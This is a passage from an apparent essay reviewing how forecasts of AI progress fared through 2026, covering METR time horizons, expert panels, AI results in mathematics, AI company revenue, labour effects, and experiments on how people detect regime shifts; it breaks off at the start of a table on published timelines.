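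So if the pace had already changed in 2024, her median shows that she was somewhat late to recognize it. Her choice was still defensible, because the four-month figure depended heavily on one noisy estimate.

Her upper range is easier to criticise. Even without accelerating further, the recent trend led to a result above her 80th percentile. If her distribution was roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, she gave about a 13% chance to 48 hours or more and about 1% to 100 hours or more. She left even less room for a change of pace in her central forecast for the ECI. The best score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, and her median for December was 169, which continues that trend.

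In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after its predecessor. Cotra then wrote, again in Planned Obsolescence, that she would now guess time horizons of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

The new estimate alone did not justify so large a revision. Starting from 12 hours, ten months of growth would lead to 32 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 68 hours with a four-month one. Passing 100 hours in that time would require a doubling time under 3.3 months. With a four-month doubling time, the ends of the estimate's confidence interval, 5.3 and 66 hours, would grow to 30 and 373 hours.

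Cotra had other evidence. METR's set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Working from very precise specifications, AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra also had a reason to expect a break. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a project lasting months is mostly made up of shorter jobs. Once AI agents can reliably do jobs of about 80 hours, some agents could divide up a larger project while others do the pieces, and the measured time horizon might rise sharply. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

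The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is far below Cotra's later guess. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still within Cotra's January range.

But a model with a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks might well have a longer one on tasks like the old ones, though the old set could not have measured it. So the result doesn't refute Cotra's guess of 100 hours, which was about tasks like the old ones.

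There may also have been a newer break, which Cotra could hardly have seen in mid-January because it would have been only three months old. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

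### An expert panel's forecast, nearly reached in weeks

The members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had more warning than Cotra. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and regularly surveys its members, who include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The best model at the time had reached 1.5 hours.

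The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, above the public's median and below the other two.

One noisy estimate could again mislead, but the forecast looks slow even without that estimate. Growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours on 31 December implies a doubling time of 7.1 months, almost exactly METR's figure for 2019 to early 2025. By April, METR had published a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. If time horizons at 80% success grow at the same rate as those at 50%, the 80% horizon would reach 5.8 hours by the end of the year at that pace. This is a much clearer case of late recognition than Cotra's forecast, because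 the panel answered three months later and its forecast still matched the old trend.

The experts' longer-range forecast was slower still. They gave even odds that an AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, a seven-month doubling time would reach eight hours in September 2027. An expert who believed both medians would expect the doubling time after 2026 to be more than two years. Some may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power, or may have read "tasks of eight hours or more" as a harder test than METR's. Otherwise, their forecast was below even the old trend. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to it.

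### Mathematics in 2026

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis less than a year after the end of 2025, when mathematics still looked like one of the easier subjects to forecast because the survey median for FrontierMath had been within one percentage point of the outcome.

That conjecture, about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct and proves the right statement.

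Between August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one. The median forecast of the 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

Many of the more sceptical panellists argued from the past record, in which mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of another solution would be 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures are almost the same as the experts' median forecasts for AI solving one of the problems, even though the past rate covers solutions by anyone.

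An event given a 10% chance has happened, which does not by itself prove the forecast was bad. Several panellists thought the question could hardly resolve by 2027 whatever AI achieved, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. The reasons that many low forecasters gave about AI itself are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than the 10% figure. They held that current kinds of AI model could not produce the deep new ideas these problems demand, and some thought an entirely new architecture was needed first. They treated AI's limits in 2025 as lasting and so neglected a possible future break. A quarter of the experts, however, gave at least even odds by 2030, often because computers can check mathematics and because AI had just won Olympiad gold.

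To show a break in a whole subject, a forecaster needs a count of solved problems rather than a single famous proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and looked up when each of the top 100 was solved. Of these, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four.

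Noise cannot explain this increase. The old average of less than one solution a year would have produced fewer than 0.5 in six months, and even the record pace of four a year would have produced two. AI's successes were also not limited to problems that a fast search can settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

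A release by OpenAI on 6 October also shows this change. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, and that it completely solved 63% of the 372. The 372 included 90 of the 500 problems that AI models ranked as most important. A result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

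*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) records mathematicians' surprise at the results. Tim Santens said he had thought one of them "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems. These reactions make a weak forecasting record because few of the mathematicians had written down a probability beforehand.

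Cotra's forecasts suggest that the change in AI capability was much larger in mathematics than elsewhere. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Several AI systems had already earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, which met her easier mathematics task. The harder one was to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal, and she judged that AI had achieved this "in spirit", though the writing perhaps fell short. Outside mathematics, no AI had organised a wedding or made a convincing festival film, and it was unclear whether one could organise a child's birthday party.

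AI succeeded at one of the five tasks to which Cotra had given a 20% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect that result, so her probabilities held up better than her surprise suggests. She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

The number of solved problems went through a break, but the ability behind it may have grown quite steadily. In a hypothetical example, the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. An AI solves every problem below its own level, which rises by one point a year.

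| AI's level | Problems solved in total | Newly solved that year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 91 | 86 |
| 9 | 635 | 544 |

Ability grows at a constant pace, but the yearly count rises more than a hundredfold in two years. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier counts would have missed this rise. Predicting it required extrapolating the ability score, which would have been accurate, and also knowing how hard open problems are on the same scale. Nobody had measured that difficulty, and the nearest substitute, FrontierMath, consists of problems that people have already solved.

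Part of the jump also reflects greater effort. Before 2026 nobody had given a capable model thousands of open problems at once, so an AI could perhaps have solved some of them a little earlier if someone had tried. Real acceleration since late 2025 may have contributed too, and the count does not show how much of the jump came from each of the three factors.

It is also a poor guide to how long the new pace will last. Fewer than 68 of djbinder's top 100 problems are left, and at the rate of the past six months AI would solve them all within about a year. The number of new solutions should fall long before then, because the remaining problems are likely to be the hardest. A forecaster could easily mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress. The share of newly posed problems that each new model solves would be a better measure, because mathematicians can keep posing new ones.

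## How forecasts of AI revenue, use and economic effects fared

Respondents to AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 forecast most benchmark scores well but underestimated AI revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is the revenue of a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year.

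### Two errors in one revenue forecast

The survey's organisers gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-2024 total at about $6.4 billion.

| | Forecast | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast | Share of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 1.36 | 48% |
| Growth | 3.40 times | 4.75 times | 1.40 | 52% |
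| Revenue at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 | 100% |

The two errors multiply (1.36 × 1.40 = 1.90), so the shares in the last column are calculated from the errors' logarithms, which are 0.31 and 0.33 out of a total of 0.64.

Only the error in predicting growth could have come from neglecting a future break. The companies were already earning the missing $1.7 billion, so leaving it out didn't involve a judgement about the future. A forecaster who predicted the growth exactly but started from $4.7 billion would still have forecast only $22.3 billion.

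The split assumes that forecasters took the $4.7 billion as current. Someone who knew that it dated from August and expected revenue to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year would also have arrived at $16 billion, because revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4 over 16 months. The whole miss would then have come from the growth rate. But Cotra, who forecast $17 billion, concluded in Planned Obsolescence that she must simply have multiplied the survey's figure, and others probably did the same.

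You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1 times in 2024, so the forecast of 3.4 times growth already allowed for a slight acceleration. Revenue then grew 4.7 times in 2025 and, up to August 2026, at a pace of 7.5 times a year.

Even so, each company's growth rate may have stayed about the same in 2025. Combined revenue grows faster as the faster-growing company's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes. Suppose OpenAI's revenue triples every year, reaching $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and Anthropic's grows tenfold every year, reaching $0.9 billion at the same date.

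| Year | Combined growth in the example | Actual combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 2025 | 4.0 times | 4.7 times |
| 2026 | 5.5 times | 7.5 times (yearly pace to August) |

Extending the two companies' revenues separately at these rates would have given a forecast of $25.5 billion for the end of 2025, 16% too low instead of 47%. The rates come from hindsight, but they are plausible. When Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to each company's revenue before the 2026 surge, the curves accounted for 98–99% of the variation.

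The median also doesn't show how much chance forecasters gave to faster growth. *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) records a Metaculus forecast on the same question from seven people. Their median was $15.7 billion, but they gave a 25% chance to more than $29.8 billion and a 15% chance to more than $40 billion. Seven people can't represent the survey's 421, but this group did allow for a surge.

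### Revenue in 2026

In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the three companies' run rate would reach $110 billion in December, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The two run rates total $131 billion, about a fifth above Cotra's median and well inside her range. xAI would add little, since its run rate was below $1 billion before SpaceX acquired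 it.

The companies themselves had planned for slower growth. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for 4 times or less. By the autumn, OpenAI's run rate had grown about 2.4 times and Anthropic's about 9 times. Companies have reason to set budgets they can beat, so these plans are weak evidence of what their managers expected. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee gave an 80% chance that both companies would meet their revenue goals for the year. That prediction looks right if the goals are the early plans, although OpenAI ended November about 20% below its later internal expectations.

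Revenue data also showed an apparent break that did not last. Epoch AI found weak evidence, with statistical odds of 7 to 1 in favour of a break, that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in July 2025 to sevenfold a year. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The slowdown may have been noise, or a second break may have reversed it, but a forecaster who relied on those odds would have underestimated revenue within months.

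You and Bye suggest that the surge came from coding agents, which became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. They compare the surge with the one that followed the launch of ChatGPT, which helped OpenAI's revenue grow more than tenfold before growth slowed to threefold in 2024.

Growth now seems to be slowing again. The two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and took about four months to double again. It then rose from $105 billion in August to about $131 billion at the end of October, which implies a doubling time of roughly eight months. Extending the August pace would have produced a forecast of about $160 billion for the end of October, more than a fifth too high.

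It is too early to call this a structural break. OpenAI's run rate was flat for two months after growing 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Forlini and Landymore both link the stall to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and a better model could restart growth. But Anthropic has warned investors that its own growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

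The figures are also rough. Forlini points out that a company can calculate a run rate from a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud platforms, while Anthropic counts the full price, so adding their figures together mixes two accounting methods.

### Public concern about AI

Forecasters in the same survey also predicted what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. The forecast was too high by a factor of 3.2, a larger proportional error than the one on revenue.

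The share had been about 0.4% in 2024. Forecasters expected it to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that most forecasters gave the exact number little thought and chose a round one, such as 1% or 2%.

Shares this small are hard to forecast and measure. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is six people and 2% is twenty. The question also asks for a single most important problem, and someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment". Forecasters overestimated this measure, which may differ from concern about AI in general. Cotra again forecast 2% for December 2026, with an 80th percentile of 7%.

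### Use, electricity and jobs

Revenue forecasts can be checked every year, but most forecasts of AI's wider effects are for 2030 or later and cannot yet be scored. LEAP's experts made several such forecasts in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published those on work and driverless cars, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes the one on data centres.

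| Measure | Starting figure | Experts' median for 2030 | Implied yearly growth | Level at the end of 2026 on a steady path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024) | 18% | 28% | 6.7% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 GW (2024) | 92 GW | 17% | 49 GW |
| Driverless share of US rideshare trips | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% | 105% | 1.1% |

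The last column allows a rough early check of the forecasts. New technologies usually spread fastest in percentage terms at the start, so a figure that barely reaches the steady path at the end of 2026 would be evidence that the 2030 forecast is too high. A figure far above the path would be weaker evidence that the forecast is too low, because growth may slow later.

The experts expected the driverless share to double every year for six years, so they were not simply extending slow trends. Superforecasters, by contrast, expected it to reach only 8% by 2030.

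**Business use.** The clearest first-hand evidence is how much companies pay for AI. OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Existing customers may have bought more, so the number of businesses using AI may not have doubled. Spending can also grow much faster than the share of work hours assisted by AI. If an office worker who already uses a chatbot all day adds a coding agent that runs overnight, the bill may rise tenfold while assisted hours stay the same. The revenue growth therefore doesn't prove that LEAP's forecast of 18% is too low.

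LEAP's experts expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Their forecast of 92 GW for data centres was within the IEA's range of 62 to 108 GW. Signed contracts give some early evidence about these forecasts. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. These commitments don't convert directly into gigawatts, and a company in trouble can renegotiate them, but they make an early halt to construction less likely.

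**Jobs.** The median expert did expect the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to depart from its past trend, growing by 2% by 2030 instead of 6.8%. Industry leaders have predicted far larger effects. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

A panel of economists surveyed in 2026 by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, expected unemployment of 4.29% in July and 4.37% in December. Their December forecast will be among the first that can be checked against official data. Of the panel, 52% thought AI would be at least a mild drag on employment over the following year.

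Total unemployment could still hide job losses in particular groups. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of such losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these were not linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them. LEAP's experts expected people with up to a year of experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies, which would match the recent low and compares with 15% in 2023. That result would not show that AI caused the decline.

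### What economists expect from more capable AI

Karger and colleagues ran a separate survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for the moderate scenario and 39% for the slow one.

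The economists' median forecast was that the US economy would grow by 2.5% a year in the five years to 2030, close to the recent average of 2.4%. Most government and private forecasts are nearer 2%. The economists expected growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario. If we treat the medians as averages, their forecast for the other two scenarios combined must be about 2.4%, since

0.14 × 3.3 + 0.86 × 2.4 ≈ 2.5

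A 14% chance of radically better AI raises the overall forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a reader who saw just the 2.5% forecast might think the economists had ignored the possibility.

The economists' modest growth forecast for the rapid scenario matters more. It may be low partly because AI could reach the scenario's level of capability as late as 2030, leaving little time to affect growth. But even for the years just before 2050, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% in this scenario, while the AI experts expected 5.3%. Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

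### Extrapolating from what AI can already do

In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that economists underestimate AI because they start from its current abilities. He accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks it cannot yet do, which have no trend to extrapolate.

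His main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows:

1. AI language models could affect 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
2. It would pay to automate 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 30%. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 15% and productivity rises by 1 / 0.85 − 1, or 17.6%.
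4. The gain for the whole economy is 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8%.

The first two figures describe AI at about the time of the estimate. If AI could do 60% of tasks ten years later, and 70% of those were profitable to automate, the same calculation would give 7.4%, about nine times as much. The 60% and 70% are only illustrative, but they show how strongly the result depends on assuming that AI's abilities will stay much the same.

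Erdil also points to earlier forecasts that failed in this way. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. A 2016 list of important AI abilities left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

His alternative is to start from what the human brain can do and estimate how much computing power developers would need to match it. He assumes that the search for good enough algorithms is equally likely to succeed at each tenfold increase in the total computing power used for it, up to a limit based on evolution, which is about 15 tenfold steps away. He expects developers to cover three of these steps by 2030, which gives a 20% chance of success, and he halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. Erdil thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for worse algorithms with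 more computing power. His method still extrapolates a trend, because it assumes that computing power will keep growing as it has, and the equal chance for each step is a guess.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI's economic effects arrive slowly even when its abilities jump, because people and organisations have to change how they work, and laws and safety rules take time to adapt. Some economists gave similar reasons in the survey by Karger and colleagues, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity only decades after they came into wide use.

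Revenue in 2025 and 2026 supports Erdil's argument. Forecasts that extended past growth were too low for 2025, and if You and Bye are right about coding agents, much of the 2026 surge came from work that AI had only recently become able to do. Customers also adopted these agents within months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits always slow adoption. But software companies may be unusually quick to adopt AI, because their workers already do their work on computers and can test a program before relying on it.

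The wider economy so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Economists still expect unemployment of about 4.4%, and studies have found at most limited effects from AI on jobs, mainly for young workers. OpenAI's flat revenue might also suggest that a new model does not automatically bring new uses, though customers who disliked GPT-6.2 could have gone to a competitor.

AI revenue could grow twentyfold without visibly affecting the economy because it started so small. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year, or about a thousandth of the world economy. If their revenue tripled three more times, it would be close to 3%, and the view that adoption is slow would be much harder to defend. If it levelled off while AI kept improving, Erdil's argument would be seriously weakened.

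## Why people revise too little or too much when a trend changes

Economists revise their growth forecasts too slowly in ordinary years, while anyone who mistook Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark for a new trend would have revised too far. Forecasting records rarely show how large the right revision would have been, so psychologists study both errors in experiments where they can calculate it.

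### Anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. The wheel looked fair but always stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the share. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

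Tversky and Kahneman explained this as anchoring, in which people start from a figure and adjust too little. The starting figure can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards far too little. A forecaster who works out the first few doublings of an exponential trend and guesses the rest could make the same mistake.

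The recent trend is a much better starting point than the arbitrary numbers used in anchoring experiments, so a forecaster who stays close to it is often right. Those experiments cannot show whether the forecaster has adjusted too little, because that depends on how large a change the new evidence justifies.

### The Bayesian answer for two blue balls

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, designed a task in which the right revision is known. A computer draws balls from an urn that contains mostly red balls. Before each draw, including the first, it may switch to an urn that contains mostly blue balls, and it never switches back. Participants see each ball but not which urn it comes from. They know the mix of colours in each urn and the chance of a switch before each draw. After every ball, they state the probability that the switch has happened.

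Suppose the red urn is 60% red, the blue urn is 60% blue, and the switch chance is 5%. The first two balls are both blue.

| What may have happened | Probability beforehand | Chance of two blue balls | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first draw | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.0180 |
| Switch before the second draw | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.0114 |
| No switch | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.1444 |

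The probability of a switch is the sum of the first two products divided by the sum of all three:

(0.0180 + 0.0114) / 0.1738 ≈ 0.17

With 90/10 urns and a 20% switch chance, the same two balls give a very different answer:

(0.1620 + 0.0144) / 0.1828 ≈ 0.965

*Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gives 0.92 for the second case, but that is the answer for a 10% chance of a switch. The next table gives the correct probability of a switch after two blue balls in four versions of the task.

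| Urns | 5% switch chance | 20% switch chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 17% | 52% |
| 90/10 | 83% | 96% |

Someone who looked only at the balls would give the same answer in all four versions. An answer of 60% would be far too high in the top left and far too low in the bottom right. Massey and Wu use the term "system neglect" for people's tendency to respond mainly to the signal and too little to its reliability and to how often regimes change. They predicted that people would overreact most where signals are noisy and change is rare, and underreact most where signals are precise and change is frequent.

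The idea extends earlier work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on coins. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but nobody knows which side. If it lands heads in four of five flips, the odds are about 13 to 1 that the favoured side is heads. If it lands heads in 32 of 60 flips, the odds are about 30 to 1. People find the first result more convincing because the share of heads is much higher, although the second is stronger evidence.

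### Three experiments

In the first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls. Massey and Wu combined three mixes of colours with four probabilities of a switch, from 2% to 20%, to make 12 conditions. They paid participants for accuracy.

People underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 conditions. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts only where underreaction should be greatest. With the most precise signals and the most frequent change, a blue ball should have raised the typical answer by 23.1 points, but people raised it by 11.6. With the noisiest signals and the rarest change, it should have raised the answer by 5.6 points, but people raised it by 2.2. These two conditions support the theory only if we measure the error in points. The shortfall in points was larger in the first condition, as predicted, but people made half of the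 correct revision there and only two fifths in the second.

The better evidence comes from a model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers. It estimates the chance of a switch that people acted as if they faced.

| Switch chance on the screen | Switch chance implied by people's answers |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 10% |

The real chances of a switch differed tenfold, but people responded as if they differed only threefold. They also made too little distinction between precise and noisy signals. With 90/10 urns, drawing a blue ball should multiply the odds of a switch by 9, but people responded as if it multiplied them by about 5.6. With 60/40 urns, it should multiply the odds by 1.5, but people responded as if it multiplied them by 2.1.

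Random error might produce a similar pattern, because precise signals more often put the correct answer near 100%, where most mistakes have to be too low. The second study, with 32 students, therefore used sequences whose correct final answers were all close to 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, with 60/40 urns and a 5% switch chance, three red balls followed by three blue ones give a 41% chance that a switch has happened. With 80/20 urns and a 15% switch chance, the much less striking sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red gives the same answer. People still gave answers that were too high in noisy, stable conditions and too low in precise, unstable ones. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons between conditions went in the predicted direction.

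In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating a probability. Overall they overreacted, changing their predictions 42% more often than a perfect forecaster would have. When the signals were noisiest and a change was least likely, they first predicted blue when the chance that the next ball would come from the blue urn averaged 11%. When the signals were most precise and a change was most likely, they waited until that chance averaged 90%.

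A perfect forecaster predicts blue as soon as that chance passes 50%. The 90% figure exaggerates how late people switched, because a single blue ball in that condition usually raises the chance from about 20% to between 75% and 78%, so even a perfect forecaster would have switched at well above 50%. No similar effect explains the 11% figure.

Massey and Wu suggest that anchoring may explain why people underreacted in the first study and overreacted in the third. People who state a probability can start from their last answer and adjust it slightly, while people choosing between red and blue can only keep their answer or switch. If this is right, the form of the question affects whether people seem to underreact or overreact to the same kind of evidence.

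### How much practice helps

Participants in the first study faced new conditions in every round, so they had little chance to learn any one condition. Li and colleagues therefore assigned each of 240 students to a single condition for 20 rounds. After each round, the students found out whether and when the switch had happened.

The students earned $11.05 on average. A perfect forecaster would have earned $12.95, and someone who always answered 50% would have earned $8.00. System neglect was somewhat weaker than in the original study but persisted. Across all rounds, 43 of 48 comparisons between conditions fitted the theory, and in the last four rounds 40 of 48 did. Only 55% of the students improved relative to a perfect forecaster, which is not statistically distinguishable from half. They improved most clearly with 90/10 urns.

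Li and colleagues explain this by how well what students learn in one round applies to the next. They found that a simple rule, adding a fixed number of points after each blue ball and changing the answer by another fixed amount after each red one, comes close to the Bayesian answer. The version of the rule that would have earned the most in one round with 90/10 urns averaged $0.76 out of a possible $0.80 across all the rounds in that condition. The best version for one round with 75/25 urns averaged only $0.22 and lost as much as $0.64 in a single round, so students who learned from that round would have learned a rule that worked poorly in others.

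The right number of points to add after a blue ball also ranged from 5 in the noisiest and most stable condition to 58 in the most precise and unstable one. A person who had practised in one of these conditions would therefore do badly in the other. AI forecasters have even less to learn from, because they get few clear results and often wait years for them.

### Is it really neglect?

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and found the same pattern. The participants treated switch chances of 1%, 5% and 10% as if they were about 3.7%, 5.2% and 6.9%.

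A reviewer of the paper accepted the pattern but questioned the explanation. The reviewer suggested that people might read the numbers correctly but then pull them towards the average of all the values in the experiment. People might instead shift their reported answers towards 50%, or some might ignore the stated numbers. Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had already addressed the pull towards the average by analysing median answers and running the second study.

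This reply is a strong argument against the explanation that people shifted their answers towards 50%, because every correct answer in the second study was already close to 50%. It is weaker against the explanation that people's estimates of the switch chance were themselves biased, because someone who treated every switch chance as about 8% would have made much the same errors.

The reviewer suggested comparing experiments with different average switch chances, and the published estimates allow a rough comparison. The average was 9.25% in Massey and Wu's first study and 5.3% in the scanner study. If people's estimates were pulled towards the average, they should have treated a 10% chance as clearly higher in the first study than in the scanner study, but they treated it as 7.1% in one and 6.9% in the other. Li and colleagues' students saw only one condition each, so they had no other values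 to average, and they still showed the pattern. People may instead rely on a general idea, formed outside the laboratory, of how often things change. That would lead to the same errors, and it may be closer to what AI forecasters do.

### What the theory predicts for AI

Nobody can calculate the right revision to an AI forecast this way, because nobody knows how reliable the signals are or how often regimes change. The ECI record covers about 20 quarters, with one well-supported break in 2024 and perhaps another since late 2025. Counting both gives an estimated 10% chance of a break per quarter, but with so few breaks the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. That interval is wider than the range of switch probabilities used in the urn experiments.

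How reliable a signal is depends on what the forecaster counts as a signal. A single time horizon estimate far above the trend is more like a blue ball from a 60/40 urn, while several measures rising together are more like a blue ball from a 90/10 urn, unless the measures share a fault. Two forecasters who see the same two surprising results could therefore reasonably put the chance of a break at 17% and 96%.

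System neglect would lead people to overreact to a single dramatic result and underreact to broad evidence of change in a fast-moving field. LEAP's time-horizon forecast in spring 2026 looks like underreaction, since both METR and Epoch AI had already published evidence of a faster pace. But some panelists may not have read the new estimates, whereas participants in the experiments saw every ball drawn.

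### The reversals in published timelines

In 2025, researchers mostly pushed back their published forecasts of when AI will match people at most mental work, and in 2026 they mostly moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are among the easiest to follow because the group revises them regularly and gives its reasons. Its scenario *AI 2027* depicted AI taking over all coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence later that year.

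| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
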